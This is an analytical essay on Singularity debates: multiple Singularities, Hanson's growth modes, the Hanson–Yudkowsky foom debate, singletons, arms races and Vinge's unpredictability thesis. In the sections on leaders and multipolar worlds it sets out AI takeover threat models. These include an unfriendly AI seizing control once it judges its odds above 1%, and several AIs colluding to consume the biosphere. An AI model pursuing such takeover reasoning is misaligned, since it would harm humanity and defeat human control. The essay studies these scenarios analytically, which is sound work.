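Ord has a more basic objection to using time horizons to look for an explosion. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of ruining its work in each hour of a task. It will finish a 69-hour task about half the time, so its horizon is 69 hours. If the chance falls to 0.1%, the horizon becomes 693 hours, and if it falls to zero, the horizon is infinite. A model could stop making mistakes on routine computer work and still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas.

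Fast progress is therefore weak evidence that growth is faster than exponential. An exponential process can double every week, while a process that will eventually become infinite can grow slowly for decades. Even steadily rising growth rates need not lead to a singularity. Ord points out that if capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would grow faster than any exponential but would still be finite on every date.

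Measurements alone cannot settle the question, because Ord's conditions depend on every future generation as well as those already measured. He suggests asking AI companies to report their generation times. If each new model takes less time to build than the last, progress could still speed up considerably. Once the times stop falling, one source of acceleration is gone. But even a steady pace may be too fast for people to respond. If AI made research ten times faster, the curve of progress would keep its shape, but people would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

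## What it would mean for there to be more than one Singularity

People on and around the forums also wrote about Singularities in the plural, although models of takeoff speed usually follow one curve, as if there were only one transition. They meant four different things by the plural. Several groups might go through the transition at about the same time, or one transition might follow another. Minds might pass through a series of levels, each incomprehensible from the one below. Or civilisations on different planets might each have a Singularity.

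### Bubbles in a pan

In *Phase transitions and Singularities*, posted to the Extropians list, Finney (2001) compared the Singularity to boiling water. Bubbles form at the bottom of the pan, grow and break free, so the water turns to steam gradually rather than all at once. Finney suggested that people might similarly cluster around a source of knowledge until they knew enough to transcend and leave, with the next group following later. Fourteen years later, Mark Zimmermann also used bubbles in a boiling liquid to describe several Singularities forming at about the same time.

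It isn't clear that each bubble would count as a Singularity. Benford wrote in 1998 that most of humanity would take no part in the Singularity and would barely notice if a few people disappeared from view. If a Singularity has to change civilisation radically, a group that becomes superhuman and then leaves hasn't produced one.

Searle (2012), a self-described deep sceptic, gave a better test case in the blog post *Could more than one singularity happen at the same time?*. Searle imagined countries taking different routes to the Singularity because their laws and needs differ. China might raise human intelligence through genetics, because it seemed to have fewer qualms about such research than Western countries. Japan might build autonomous robots because it was short of workers, and the United States might build them to spare its soldiers. If China produced superhuman people in the same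 decade as America produced superhuman machines, the case for counting two Singularities would be strong.

Finney's comparison also allows for a soft takeoff in which the number of Singularities may have no definite answer. At high enough temperature and pressure, liquid and gas stop being distinct. Heating and compressing water past this critical point, then lowering the pressure, can turn it from liquid into gas without boiling. Finney thought people might likewise transcend so gradually that they never noticed.

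### One after another

Hanson had criticised Vinge for expecting too much too soon, but he later forecast very rapid growth himself. In June 1998 he told the Extropians, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), that economic history looked like a sequence of growth modes, each with a steady doubling time. The next mode might arrive within about fifty years and double the economy every one month to four years. In a 2000 post, *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, he shortened his estimate of the doubling time to weeks.

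The forecast changed so much because he had changed the model. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, used 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. He first fitted them with a plain sum of exponentials. He then combined old and new modes, x and y, with a formula that lets each changeover be sharp or gradual:

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

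When a is 1, this is an ordinary sum. The larger a is, the more sudden the switch. The best fit gave an a of 2.4 for the switch to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for the switch to industry, which farming helped.

| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Dominant from | Doubling time, flexible formula | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
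| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The two models fit about equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, and they have the same number of adjustable parameters. Yet the plain sum has three past transitions, while the flexible formula has two because it represents the slow rise of industry as a single change. So even with the whole record, Hanson could not determine the number of transitions from the data alone.

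In 2008 Robin Hanson summarised the argument in IEEE Spectrum. His article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, calls farming and industry past singularities and the coming one "at least the third one, and perhaps the fifth". The count of five includes two speculative earlier eras, the growth of the universe and the growth of animal brains.

In the same article he expected the next mode to double the economy every week to month. He based this on earlier speed-ups of 60 to 250 times, but dividing the present doubling time of 15 years by those numbers gives about three weeks to three months. His shorter estimate is closer to the result of the flexible formula, which starts from 6.3 years.

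Others doubt that there are separate modes. An analysis from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, describes the same history as continuous acceleration, in which the economy has on average doubled faster the bigger it has become. It also reports that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019. That 19-year doubling doesn't fit well with either steady acceleration or Hanson's move towards a 6.3-year doubling time. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, someone who had built a statistical model of this history conceded that the data may be too poor for elaborate mathematics to improve on informal debate. In his December 2000 revision, Hanson claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster mode within a century.

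Hanson's singularities also differ from Vinge's because they don't require greater intelligence. Farmers and factory owners were no more intelligent than the people before them. Hanson expected the next singularity to come from brain emulations only as intelligent as people. They would be cheap to copy, and he thought abundant skilled labour would be enough to transform growth. Someone could therefore accept Hanson's third singularity and still think Vinge's will never happen.

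At the 2009 Singularity Summit, according to Searle, Michael Nielsen raised the possibility of two Singularities in quick succession, the first based on digital computers and the second on quantum computers designed by digital AIs. This sequence is closer to Vinge's meaning. Quantum computers use the behaviour of very small particles to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary machines can. It is unclear why the quantum stage should count as a second Singularity. If AIs were already improving everything they ran on, quantum hardware might be one more upgrade, as transistors were after vacuum tubes. The case for a second Singularity would be stronger if digital AI had stopped improving and quantum computers restarted its progress.

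The same question arises for the three types of intelligence explosion that researchers at Forethought distinguish. In the narrowest, AI improves only its software. In a broader one, it also designs better chips, and in the broadest, it also takes over making them. Software is the quickest to change, so the three might come in that order. If each began before the last had slowed down, most people would see one explosion getting broader. If software improvements ran out and better chips restarted rapid progress only after ten slow years, it would be natural to count two explosions.

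Searle also gave a reason why a second Singularity might never come. Superintelligent people might not want to build an AI that made them obsolete, and a digital AI might not want to design its quantum replacement. He wrote that "perhaps only human beings" are stupid enough to do that willingly. Chalmers raised the same worry, that superhuman machines might decline to build successors. It is a stronger worry when the successors are of a different kind, because their interests are harder to guarantee.

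### Levels of mind

Orion's Arm is an online science-fiction project set in a shared far future. Its *Singularity Levels*, first published in 2001, describes six levels of superhuman mind, SI:1 to SI:6. A mind at SI:1 thinks thousands of times faster than a person and solves problems that no ordinary person could. An SI:2 mind is to an SI:1 mind as an SI:1 mind is to a person, and a mind at SI:6 is spread over thousands of planet-sized computers. Reaching the next level takes new forms of thought as well as more hardware, and the results are "completely inconceivable" to minds at lower levels.

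The background rules for the Orion's Arm stories adopt Vinge's idea of a point beyond which ordinary minds can't follow, but they repeat it at every level and leave out any single, worldwide Singularity. In *Singularities*, only a tiny number of minds ever become superhuman, and AIs do so long before biological minds. A Singularity here is a threshold, so a thousand minds could cross the first one over a thousand years and it would still be the First Singularity.

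This setting makes the concept clear but is no evidence for it, because its writers chose the number of levels. It does include the sensible warning that no mind can verify the level of one above it, so ordinary people have to take a god's word for whether it is at SI:4 or SI:5.

Damien Sullivan doubted in 1998 that there was even one such threshold above humanity. He thought people could act as general-purpose computers, so a superhuman mind would differ from a human one only in speed and memory, not in kind, as a computer differs from a wristwatch. If he was right, humans have already crossed the last real threshold. But he granted that understanding might need more memory than people have, and an idea that would take someone a million years to follow is in practice incomprehensible.

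### Singularities around other stars

Yudkowsky wrote in 1998, under the heading of facts, that every race in the cosmos goes through savagery, civilisation and science into a Singularity, unless it dies out first. He gave no evidence, and none existed, because nobody has observed an alien civilisation.

Bostrom's comment in the same exchange suggests a reason for doubt, since he expected a superintelligence to colonise space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If many races in our galaxy had reached that stage long ago, one should probably have arrived by now. Vinge's explanation was that such civilisations are too weird for anyone to interact with. If so, our failure to see them is little evidence that they don't exist. Yudkowsky's claim could also be true if other races are extremely rare.

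If these Singularities happen, distance would keep them separate. Nothing travels faster than light, so a civilisation a thousand light-years away would wait two thousand years for the answer to a question. Two such civilisations might exchange knowledge, but they could hardly act as one government or one mind. If their transitions happened 500 years apart, no signal from either could arrive in time to affect the other, and according to relativity, observers moving fast enough could disagree about which came first.

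Light speed is much less of an obstacle on Earth, where a signal can reach the far side and return in about 0.13 seconds. To a mind running a million times faster than a person's, that would feel like a day and a half. Such a delay is slow for a conversation but short enough to run a joint organisation, so two superintelligences on Earth could merge if they wanted to.

### When to count two

To count Singularities, people need a way to tell two of them from two stages of one. Historians usually speak of one Industrial Revolution, even though Britain, Germany and Japan industrialised in different generations, because the methods spread from one country to the next. But a Japanese government deciding how to respond in the 1860s had good reason to treat Japan's industrialisation as a separate event.

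Here are four possible tests, applied to two cases. In the first case, one laboratory builds a superintelligence in January and a rival with similar methods builds another in July. In the second case, superintelligent AI arrives, and five years later people begin uploading their minds.

| Test | Two laboratories, six months apart | AI, then uploading |
|---|---|---|
| Would each have happened without the other? | Yes, unless the rival copied the first system | Not if the AI did the research that made uploading possible |
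| Do different people or machines control them? | Yes, unless one takes over the other | Only if the uploads control their own computers |
| Does growth settle down in between? | Only if the first takeoff is over well before July | Quite possibly |
| Does the second have its own prediction horizon? | Probably not | Yes for the people who upload, but perhaps not for the AI |

The two laboratories' successes look like two Singularities by cause and control. They look more like one by the other tests, since anyone who saw the first laboratory succeed in January could have predicted that a close rival would follow. Counting them as one might be reasonable for an economist studying the growth curve, but it would be a serious mistake for a diplomat, who would need to prepare for two superintelligences.

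Uploading is harder to classify. Vinge would count it only if the uploads were more than human, and a copy of an ordinary mind running at ordinary speed wouldn't be. Hanson would count uploading on its own, because it would make skilled labour cheap. But if AI had done that five years earlier, the uploads might hardly affect growth, and Hanson would have little reason to add another transition. The people who uploaded would still have gone through a change they couldn't see beyond, which fits Chislenko's remark that every horizon belongs to some observer.

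### Which kinds matter on Earth

The four kinds of multiple Singularity don't depend on one another. A single machine could climb all six of the Orion's Arm levels in an afternoon, under one owner and from one cause. Two laboratories could reach the same level on the same day, and no further levels might follow. The economy could pass through two more of Hanson's growth modes while the machines remained fully understandable. Every civilisation in the galaxy could have exactly one Singularity. Evidence for one kind is therefore poor evidence for another. For example, the history of farming and industry gives no reason to expect several laboratories to succeed at once.

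Simultaneous transitions matter to planners because a safeguard built into one group's machine does not control another's. If several groups are likely to succeed, a plan needs a way for them to agree, or for one to survive what another does.

Successive transitions matter because the first may determine who can respond to the next. For example, if one company came to own all the chip factories during a software explosion, everyone else would have little influence over a later hardware explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a similar problem without counting Singularities. It argues that AI could fit a century of technological progress into a few years and force people to make "hard-to-reverse decisions, in rapid succession", on matters such as new weapons, space resources and the moral standing of digital minds.

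There may also be very little time between one transition and the next. Hanson's modes have each lasted roughly seven to ten doublings. If the next one doubled the economy every two weeks and lasted eight doublings, it would be over in sixteen weeks. A further mode a hundred times faster would double the economy about every three hours and last about a day. Physical limits would surely interfere, and Hanson expected growth to reach them within a few decades at most. But a period of steady growth can span several doublings and still be too short for a parliament to pass a law.

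Levels of mind matter less for now, because people can't tell how many there are. But the possibility of several levels is a reason for planners not to assume that a method for checking a slightly superhuman AI will work on a much more capable one. Singularities around other stars hardly matter, since nobody on Earth can hasten, prevent or join them.

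## Whether one project would leave all others behind

If several groups are trying to build a superintelligence, the first to finish might be able to stop the rest from finishing. It would then be a singleton, at least on Earth. Or the others might soon catch up, leaving a multipolar world with several powerful groups and none in control of the rest. The outcome depends largely on how quickly the leader improves and how quickly the others can learn what it knows.

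### Growth against diffusion

In his comment for Hanson's 1998 exchange, Sandberg compared how fast technology grows with how fast knowledge of it spreads. Technology is cumulative because a new tool helps its first users get the next one early. If technology grows faster than the knowledge spreads, the differences between groups also grow, and they grow exponentially when technology does. Sandberg noted that many poor countries were doing reasonably well but looked almost static next to the West.

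Trade, publication and imitation all narrow the gap between the leaders and everyone else. An advanced group can gain by specialising and trading with a less advanced one, and it can sell information and still have it. A scientist who has published very little can read everyone else's papers, and people who start late can copy the results of expensive research without paying for it. In Sweden, almost nobody but the rich had a mobile phone in the 1980s, and by 1998 a sizeable share of the population did. But people with advanced information may trade it mainly with others who have some to offer, and faster spread won't close the gap if new technologies arrive even faster.

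Sandberg also doubted that a small group could get far ahead in everything. As knowledge grows, each project needs specialists from more fields, and a group that hires them is no longer small. He guessed that to keep developing technology indefinitely by itself, a group would have to be somewhere between the size of a small nation and that of the whole world economy.

This estimate is the part of his analysis that AI could change most. A company that ran a million copies of an AI with expert knowledge of every field would have as many specialists in-house as a small nation has. It would still depend on others for chips and electricity.

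### Four conditions for dominance

Some forum members expected a "dominant technology", one that gives its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. Sandberg set four conditions for such a technology and mentioned nuclear weapons as one that had failed to dominate. The table applies his conditions to the four years when only the United States had these weapons.

| Condition | The United States, 1945 to 1949 |
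|---|---|
| No other technology can stop it, and neither can hiding or infiltration | Not met: defenders could shoot down bombers, and Soviet spies had infiltrated the bomb project |
| The owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing a rival technology | Not met: the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 |
| The owner can detect attempts to develop one | Barely met: American aircraft detected fallout from the Soviet test, but only afterwards |
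| The owner is clearly willing to use it to gain control, even if desperate opponents might strike back irrationally | Not met: some Americans urged a preventive war, but the government didn't start one |

Sandberg thought superintelligence was unlikely to do better, because there would be earlier research, competing groups and early prototypes. This is a good argument against a lone inventor surprising the world, but a superintelligent AI, unlike a bomb, might design a better version of itself and search for rival projects. It could therefore help its owner stay ahead and detect rivals, conditions that the United States failed or barely met.

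### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing about whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could improve itself so quickly that nobody else would matter. Hanson also expected fast growth, but thought improvements would spread through the economy and speed up many groups together.

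Hanson started with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps the important improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team never came close to taking over anything. Hanson concluded that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

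Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback had been too weak, because using computers to make better computers didn't help enough, and someone who buys chips and electricity can't improve them. He argued that a project gains more from each discovery if it makes more of what it needs itself. He guessed that if someone had sent a modern computer back to 1950, even the Soviet Union couldn't have used it to take over the world, because the computer industry depends on a supply chain of chip factories. A machine that could make nearly anything, including copies of itself, might have been enough if it came with a library of designs.

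Yudkowsky's most vivid example is a close race to upload human minds, in which one country gets its uploads working a day before anyone else. Computers can already run the uploads ten thousand times faster than a brain, so an hour gives them more than a year of thinking time, which they could use to make themselves faster. Even if they never got faster, they could do 27 years of research during the one-day lead. Yudkowsky said he didn't really believe in this scenario and meant it to show how unstable a race becomes when the product can do the research.

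Hanson's general objection to such stories came from his 1999 essay. He thought futurists expected far too much autarky, or self-sufficiency, perhaps because people evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they used. A local takeover would require progress in some area to depend only on advances that a small group could keep making at will, and that progress would have to be enough to take over the world. Hanson knew of no modern technology that met both conditions.

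He also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap tends to grow when winning once makes it easier to win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to shrink when information leaks, competitors use common standards, or firms need supplies from one another. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He said he gave most of his attention to this and a few other factors.

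Hanson and Yudkowsky also agreed about some cases. Hanson accepted that a group might gain enormous wealth if it made the last breakthrough in brain emulation when computers were already much cheaper than human workers. Yudkowsky accepted that the first group would get no special advantage if emulation came first, when computers could run an emulated brain at only a hundredth of human speed.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how long an AI would take to improve. As Hanson understood him, Yudkowsky expected an AI to go from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week. Hanson found this the hardest part to believe, because a week is much shorter than one team's usual lead over another, or the time other teams need to react. If the same improvement took five years, even Yudkowsky's self-improving AI would probably have rivals.

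Some events since 2008 support Hanson. Yudkowsky had expected AI projects to have trouble using one another's work because their designs differed so much. Today's leading companies mostly train similar kinds of neural network, and a good idea from one is often useful to another. They also sell access to their models, which UberTool would have refused to do. But recursivity, the factor Yudkowsky stressed most, is also increasing as AI takes over more of the companies' research.

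### What a four-month lead is worth

A lead in time can be worth very little or a great deal. If capability doubles every D months and a rival follows the same path L months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of:

2^(L/D)

The table shows what this means for a lead of four months.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage after a four-month lead | Lead needed to be ten times ahead |
|---|---|---|
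| Year | 1.26 times | 3 years and 4 months |
| Four months | 2 times | 13 months |
| Two weeks | About 400 times | Under 7 weeks |

The rival is exactly four months behind the leader in every row, but those four months contain more doublings in the last row than in the first. A takeoff can therefore turn a harmless lead into an overwhelming one even if no project falls further behind in time.

This also quantifies Sandberg's comparison of growth and diffusion. If the doubling time fell from a year to two weeks, rivals would have to cut their delay from four months to less than five days to keep the leader only 1.26 times ahead. They might manage this if they could steal a copy of the leader's AI, but almost certainly not if catching up meant building a new data centre.

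The formula doesn't show what a leader could do with its advantage. A company with 400 times as many AI researchers might find a weapon that nobody can defend against, or it might run into diminishing returns and find little that its rivals had missed. The formula also holds only if the leader doesn't hit a bottleneck, which would give everyone else time to catch up.

### Leads in 2026

The lead among public AI models changed within weeks in September 2026. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 on 7 September. The index combines many tests into one score. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead with 58.

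Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were further behind. According to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its best model, the highest score in its comparison of open models. That leaves a gap of nearly 12 points, but converting it to months requires knowing how fast scores on the same index rise. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a different scale, a four-month lead would be about 5 points at the recent pace.

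If these were the only leads, a singleton would look unlikely in the near future, because several companies are close together and METR's time horizon has been doubling about every four months, not every two weeks. But public rankings cover only models that people outside the company can test. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). A company's lead inside its own laboratories, where an intelligence explosion would start, could be longer than the rankings suggest, or shorter if a rival also has an unreleased model.

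### What the leader could do

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, wrote that a singleton's powers must include preventing any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and controlling major features of its territory, such as taxation. A "decisive lead" in AI or nanotechnology could produce a singleton, because the leader could use its technology to keep others from catching up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, large enough to achieve complete world domination.

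Someone can have this advantage without becoming a singleton. A company might give it up by publishing its methods, for example. A singleton can also form without anyone getting ahead. Bostrom counts a democratic world republic, and even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces, if it coordinates the whole world well enough. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, partly because human organisation had grown from bands to nation states and international bodies. This trend is fairly weak evidence, because the number of independent countries has grown a great deal since 1945, mostly as empires broke up.

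In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) described a scenario he called "the Pause", in which a benevolent group with powerful nanotechnology confiscates everyone else's advanced technology and declares a thousand-year holiday so that humanity can rest. During the holiday, nobody ages or becomes superhuman. He thought the scenario was fun but very unlikely, because programming nanotechnology would be too hard for one group to gain that much control.

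By 2008 Yudkowsky was more worried about an AI that didn't care about people. He supposed that such an AI, with a decisive first-mover advantage, would get 10 units of whatever it wanted by trading with humanity and 1,000 by taking over the universe, so it would obviously take over. These numbers are invented, but they lead to a more worrying conclusion than his. If a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing, and it cares only about the average result, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 1%, so it wouldn't wait for a decisive advantage.

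Hanson raised the related worry that an AI project that announces a plan to take over the world could start a serious conflict with everyone who believes it, even if new AIs can't in fact take over easily.

### An AI that stays out of the way

In his 1998 comment, Nielsen questioned whether the most intelligent agent would want to dominate. He distinguished "Dominant AI", which seizes control of every area where people care about being in charge, from "Limited AI", which doesn't. A Limited AI might be far more intelligent than people and occupy a niche they hardly use. He gave Richard Feynman, who never ran for president, as an example of a highly intelligent person who didn't seek political power. People and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on the definition of dominant, and they mostly need different things.

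One project could then be far ahead of the others in intelligence without changing human politics much. People might even use a Limited AI the way they use the mould that makes penicillin.

Vinge liked the comparison with bacteria and suggested that superintelligences might prefer to live somewhere else, such as the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster. But he noted that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck here. Yudkowsky raised a harder objection, that an AI with no wish to rule people could still want the energy and matter they depend on. Humans kill insects when they build roads, though they have nothing against most of them. Nielsen's scenario therefore works only if the AI wants different resources from people as well as different work, or cares about leaving them enough.

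### Two states in a close race

Vinge's example suggests that a close race between projects is no safer than one with a runaway leader. He imagined two states, each with a military programme to build a superintelligence and each convinced that the first to succeed will win permanently. They spy on each other with better and better technology. When the race comes down to its final hours, both sides take very big chances. Vinge thought a hard takeoff during such a race was one of the few developments that might cause human extinction.

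A short lead is dangerous because it leaves little time for caution. Suppose a safety check on a new AI takes three months. A state four months ahead can do the check and still finish first. If it is only two weeks ahead, the check will put it about eleven weeks behind a rival that skips it. Both states might prefer that everybody did the check, but each has to guess what the other is doing, and a wrong guess could be fatal.

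Hanson argued that the state that is behind might be especially reckless. If the leader will probably win an ordinary race, the other side does better by taking a risk that might fail badly but might also put it ahead. He also warned that total war over a technology is a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does, so he disliked even casual talk of AI as a contest that one side must win.

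Yudkowsky replied that he had never called for a war, and that whether one project would dominate depended on the technology. He described three possibilities. Progress might be smooth enough that no project could dominate, even if they all kept their work secret. It might be steeper, so that a secretive project could pull ahead through compound growth, but projects that shared their results would stay level. Or there might be cliffs, where one more discovery would let a project take over even if everyone had shared all their results until then. He thought nanotechnology was probably the second case and AI the third.

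Hanson's warning matters most in the steep case, because there whether the projects share depends on what they expect. If cliffs exist, refusing to discuss them won't remove them. But it is hard to know beforehand which case applies, and governments that wrongly assume a cliff may behave just like Vinge's two states.

A longer lead would give the leading project time to be careful, so people who worry about a reckless race have some reason to want one project well ahead. But it would also make a decisive strategic advantage more likely, which gives people who worry about domination reason to want the others close behind.

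### When several powers could last

A multipolar world is stable only if nobody can get from rough equality to complete control before the others respond. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, nanotechnology arrives in stages. By the time one country has machines that can build themselves from raw materials, many others have slightly worse ones, and nuclear missiles still deter an attack. That balance could survive one country being a week ahead, but probably not a technology that could disable all the missiles in an afternoon.

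The rivals must also be able to see what the others are doing. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post *Singletons Rule OK* (2008), people discussed how a world without a singleton could stop a powerful sadist from filling a private solar system with tortured minds. A commenter named Russell suggested that a hundred neighbours could threaten the sadist with giant lasers. Yudkowsky asked how the neighbours would know what he was doing, since a star's brightness doesn't show what its owner is computing. Russell answered that a project that size would need subcontractors and leave traces, and that a healthy society could check roughly how people use its resources. Two countries that promise not to train a dangerous AI face the same problem, because inspectors can find a data centre more easily than they can tell what it is running.

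Even when cheating is easy to see, someone must be willing and able to punish it. Another commenter, Carl, doubted that selfish agents would spend resources protecting strangers, and Russell suggested that they could share the offender's property. Their chance of winning depends on how easy it is to attack compared with defending. If attacking is much easier, each power has a reason to strike before the others do. If defending is easier, a weaker power can survive, but the sadist can survive too. Trade may also discourage attacks, because a country that needs its neighbour's factories would lose by destroying them.

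Agreements could keep any one power from pulling ahead if the powers could enforce them, perhaps by inspecting one another's AI software. In 1998 Yudkowsky expected cheaters to break any arrangement for all of humanity to become superhuman at the same pace. An agreement strong enough to stop every cheater might also turn the group into a singleton. Carl pointed out that Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes a moral code that its followers enforce, and Russell replied that the present world would then already be a singleton. Russell was stretching the definition, because no present institution can reliably stop an arms race or a war. But there is no clear point at which a group of powers with a well-enforced treaty becomes a single power with many members.

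A stable balance among several AIs might not include people. Yudkowsky thought that if several unfriendly AIs developed together and traded improvements, they might reach a compromise and use up the biosphere. Having several AIs instead of one would then make no difference to people.

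## Whether anyone can plan for what comes after

To decide whether one powerful AI or several would be better for people, we need some idea of how they would behave. Vinge often denied that anyone could have such an idea. In his 1993 essay, he wrote of an "opaque wall across the future". In an interview from the 1990s, which survives as Wired's *Singular Visionary* (2010), he called things beyond the Singularity "completely unknowable". He told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke much the same. If he was literally right, nobody can choose an action today based on its effects after a Singularity.

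### Why strict unpredictability rules out steering

Suppose someone can either fund research on safe AI (A) or buy a boat (B). As far as the world after the Singularity is concerned, the case for A over B is the sum, over every possible outcome o, of:

[P(o given A) − P(o given B)] × V(o)

P is the chance of the outcome and V is how good it would be. If people can know nothing about that world, they have no grounds to think any outcome is more likely with the research than with the boat, so the sum gives them no reason to prefer either.

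Bostrom made this argument in words in his 1998 comment. It has four steps:

1. If Unpredictability is true, people not only lack knowledge of the world after the Singularity but can't get any.
2. So they can't anticipate how present actions would affect that world.
3. A reason to steer the Singularity towards a good outcome depends on anticipating such effects.
4. So nobody has a reason to try to make it happen in a desirable way.

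Bostrom meant this as a warning about Unpredictability, a claim he rejected and thought tended to create "a mental block". The argument doesn't refute the claim, since an unwelcome consequence can still be true. It also doesn't rule out every reason to act. A person who likes the present world could try to delay the Singularity just to have more years of it, without knowing what follows.

Vinge did not always keep to the strict claim. In the Wired interview he said that smarter-than-human machines would mean the end of the human era, which is a prediction about what comes after the singularity. His milder phrase, "qualitatively less understandable", doesn't lead to Bostrom's conclusion, because people could still understand something about a less understandable future.

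### Goldfish, insects and universal computers

Vinge supported his claim mainly with an analogy. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to the present, he would need only a day or two to catch up, but nobody could explain the present to a goldfish. People could likewise understand the changes that past inventions brought, but Vinge expected the changes brought by superhuman intelligence to be as incomprehensible to them as the present is to a goldfish.

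Hanson replied that this treats intelligence as a ladder on which no creature can understand another far enough above it. He thought goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. People have general language and sciences of the mind that already cover many kinds of possible mind. Hanson pointed out that even a very stupid computer can deal with almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail, and that people had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. Groups also understand things that no single member does.

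This is a good answer to the claim that a superhuman mind would be wholly beyond our understanding. It gives less reason to think we could predict the details of what such a mind would do, just as a psychologist who knows a lot about chess players in general still can't say which opening a stranger will choose.

Finney questioned whether even insects understand as little as the analogy suggests. In one of the posts by Finney and colleagues, he proposed translating "understanding" into something an insect can do. A butterfly behaves as if it had a simple model of the world in which large animals are possible threats. It avoids people, some of whom would have tried to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have done very well living alongside humans. So people might predict the aspects of superhuman behaviour that matter to them, even if they couldn't understand most of it.

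Insects, however, got these instincts through natural selection, as those that behaved wrongly died over an enormous number of generations. People planning for a Singularity may get only one attempt. A cockroach's model also stops working when someone invents an insecticide, and a planner would want to foresee that kind of event.

Damien Sullivan relied on his view that people are universal computers, slower than a superhuman mind but not different in kind. He pictured all truths as a square and human knowledge as a branching tree inside it. A newborn superhuman might find every branch obvious and quickly add several more layers, but these would still be inside the square, and a person with enough time could follow them. Sullivan admitted that he might never find out if he was wrong.

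If a mind thinks a million times faster than a person, a person would need 114 years without sleep to work through one hour of its thought. Sullivan's argument therefore gives hope that people could eventually understand a superintelligence, but not that they could understand it in time to do anything about it.

Planners don't always need to follow a superintelligence's reasoning. For example, a beginner at chess can predict that Deep Blue will win without being able to predict any of its moves.

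Yudkowsky was impatient with the exchange. In a list post, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), he wrote that the debate was either about how a specific AI would work, which is an argument about real things, or about "battling analogies", which nobody can resolve. He was right that a person can always find another animal for an analogy. But the analogies did separate two claims that Vinge had treated as one: that people couldn't follow a superhuman mind's reasoning, and that they couldn't predict anything about what it would do.

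### What Vinge conceded

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. Vinge still felt that superhumans would be unknowable, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible.

He now thought that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human mind. People already depend on unconscious mental processes, including much of their creativity. A superhuman could likewise have an ordinary decision-maker supported by extraordinarily good intuition. Human chief executives already fill that decision-making role in the companies that Sullivan called superintelligences.

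Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, welcomed this concession. He granted in return that future minds might have styles of thought radically different from ours, then argued about dates. A being like the one Vinge described could tell people what it wanted and what it had decided, but perhaps not why its intuition favoured that decision, so its decisions might be hard to check.

Hanson also asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded anyone for analysing life after the Singularity. Vinge didn't quite do that, but he said that he enjoyed such speculation and that in a soft takeoff it would be "a matter of life and death". He didn't explain why, but presumably people would spend years living alongside minds slightly beyond their own, and could act on their guesses and correct the bad ones. Speculation seems no less important before a hard takeoff, though, because people couldn't correct their guesses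 afterwards.

Vinge had already tried to predict what would come after the Singularity. In a 1996 essay for a science-fiction convention, he imagined a network of billions of minds, many of them superhuman, that constantly merge and split. He based it on bacteria, which swap genes so freely that a losing strain's solutions can survive in others, and on companies, whose knowledge often outlasts them. He hoped that competition between superhumans would be similarly gentle. He had reasons for this prediction, though it may not reassure people who expect to be on the losing side.

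Vernor Vinge continued to think that people can no more understand life after the Singularity than a goldfish can understand human life. In 2008 he told David Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, that he probably believed more strongly than most people in an "event horizon" beyond which no one can foresee events, though he qualified this for a transition that takes years.

### What people might still predict

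Nielsen thought the word "unpredictable" made the problem look harder than it is. Predicting something only requires judging some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 US election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence strongly suggested he would.

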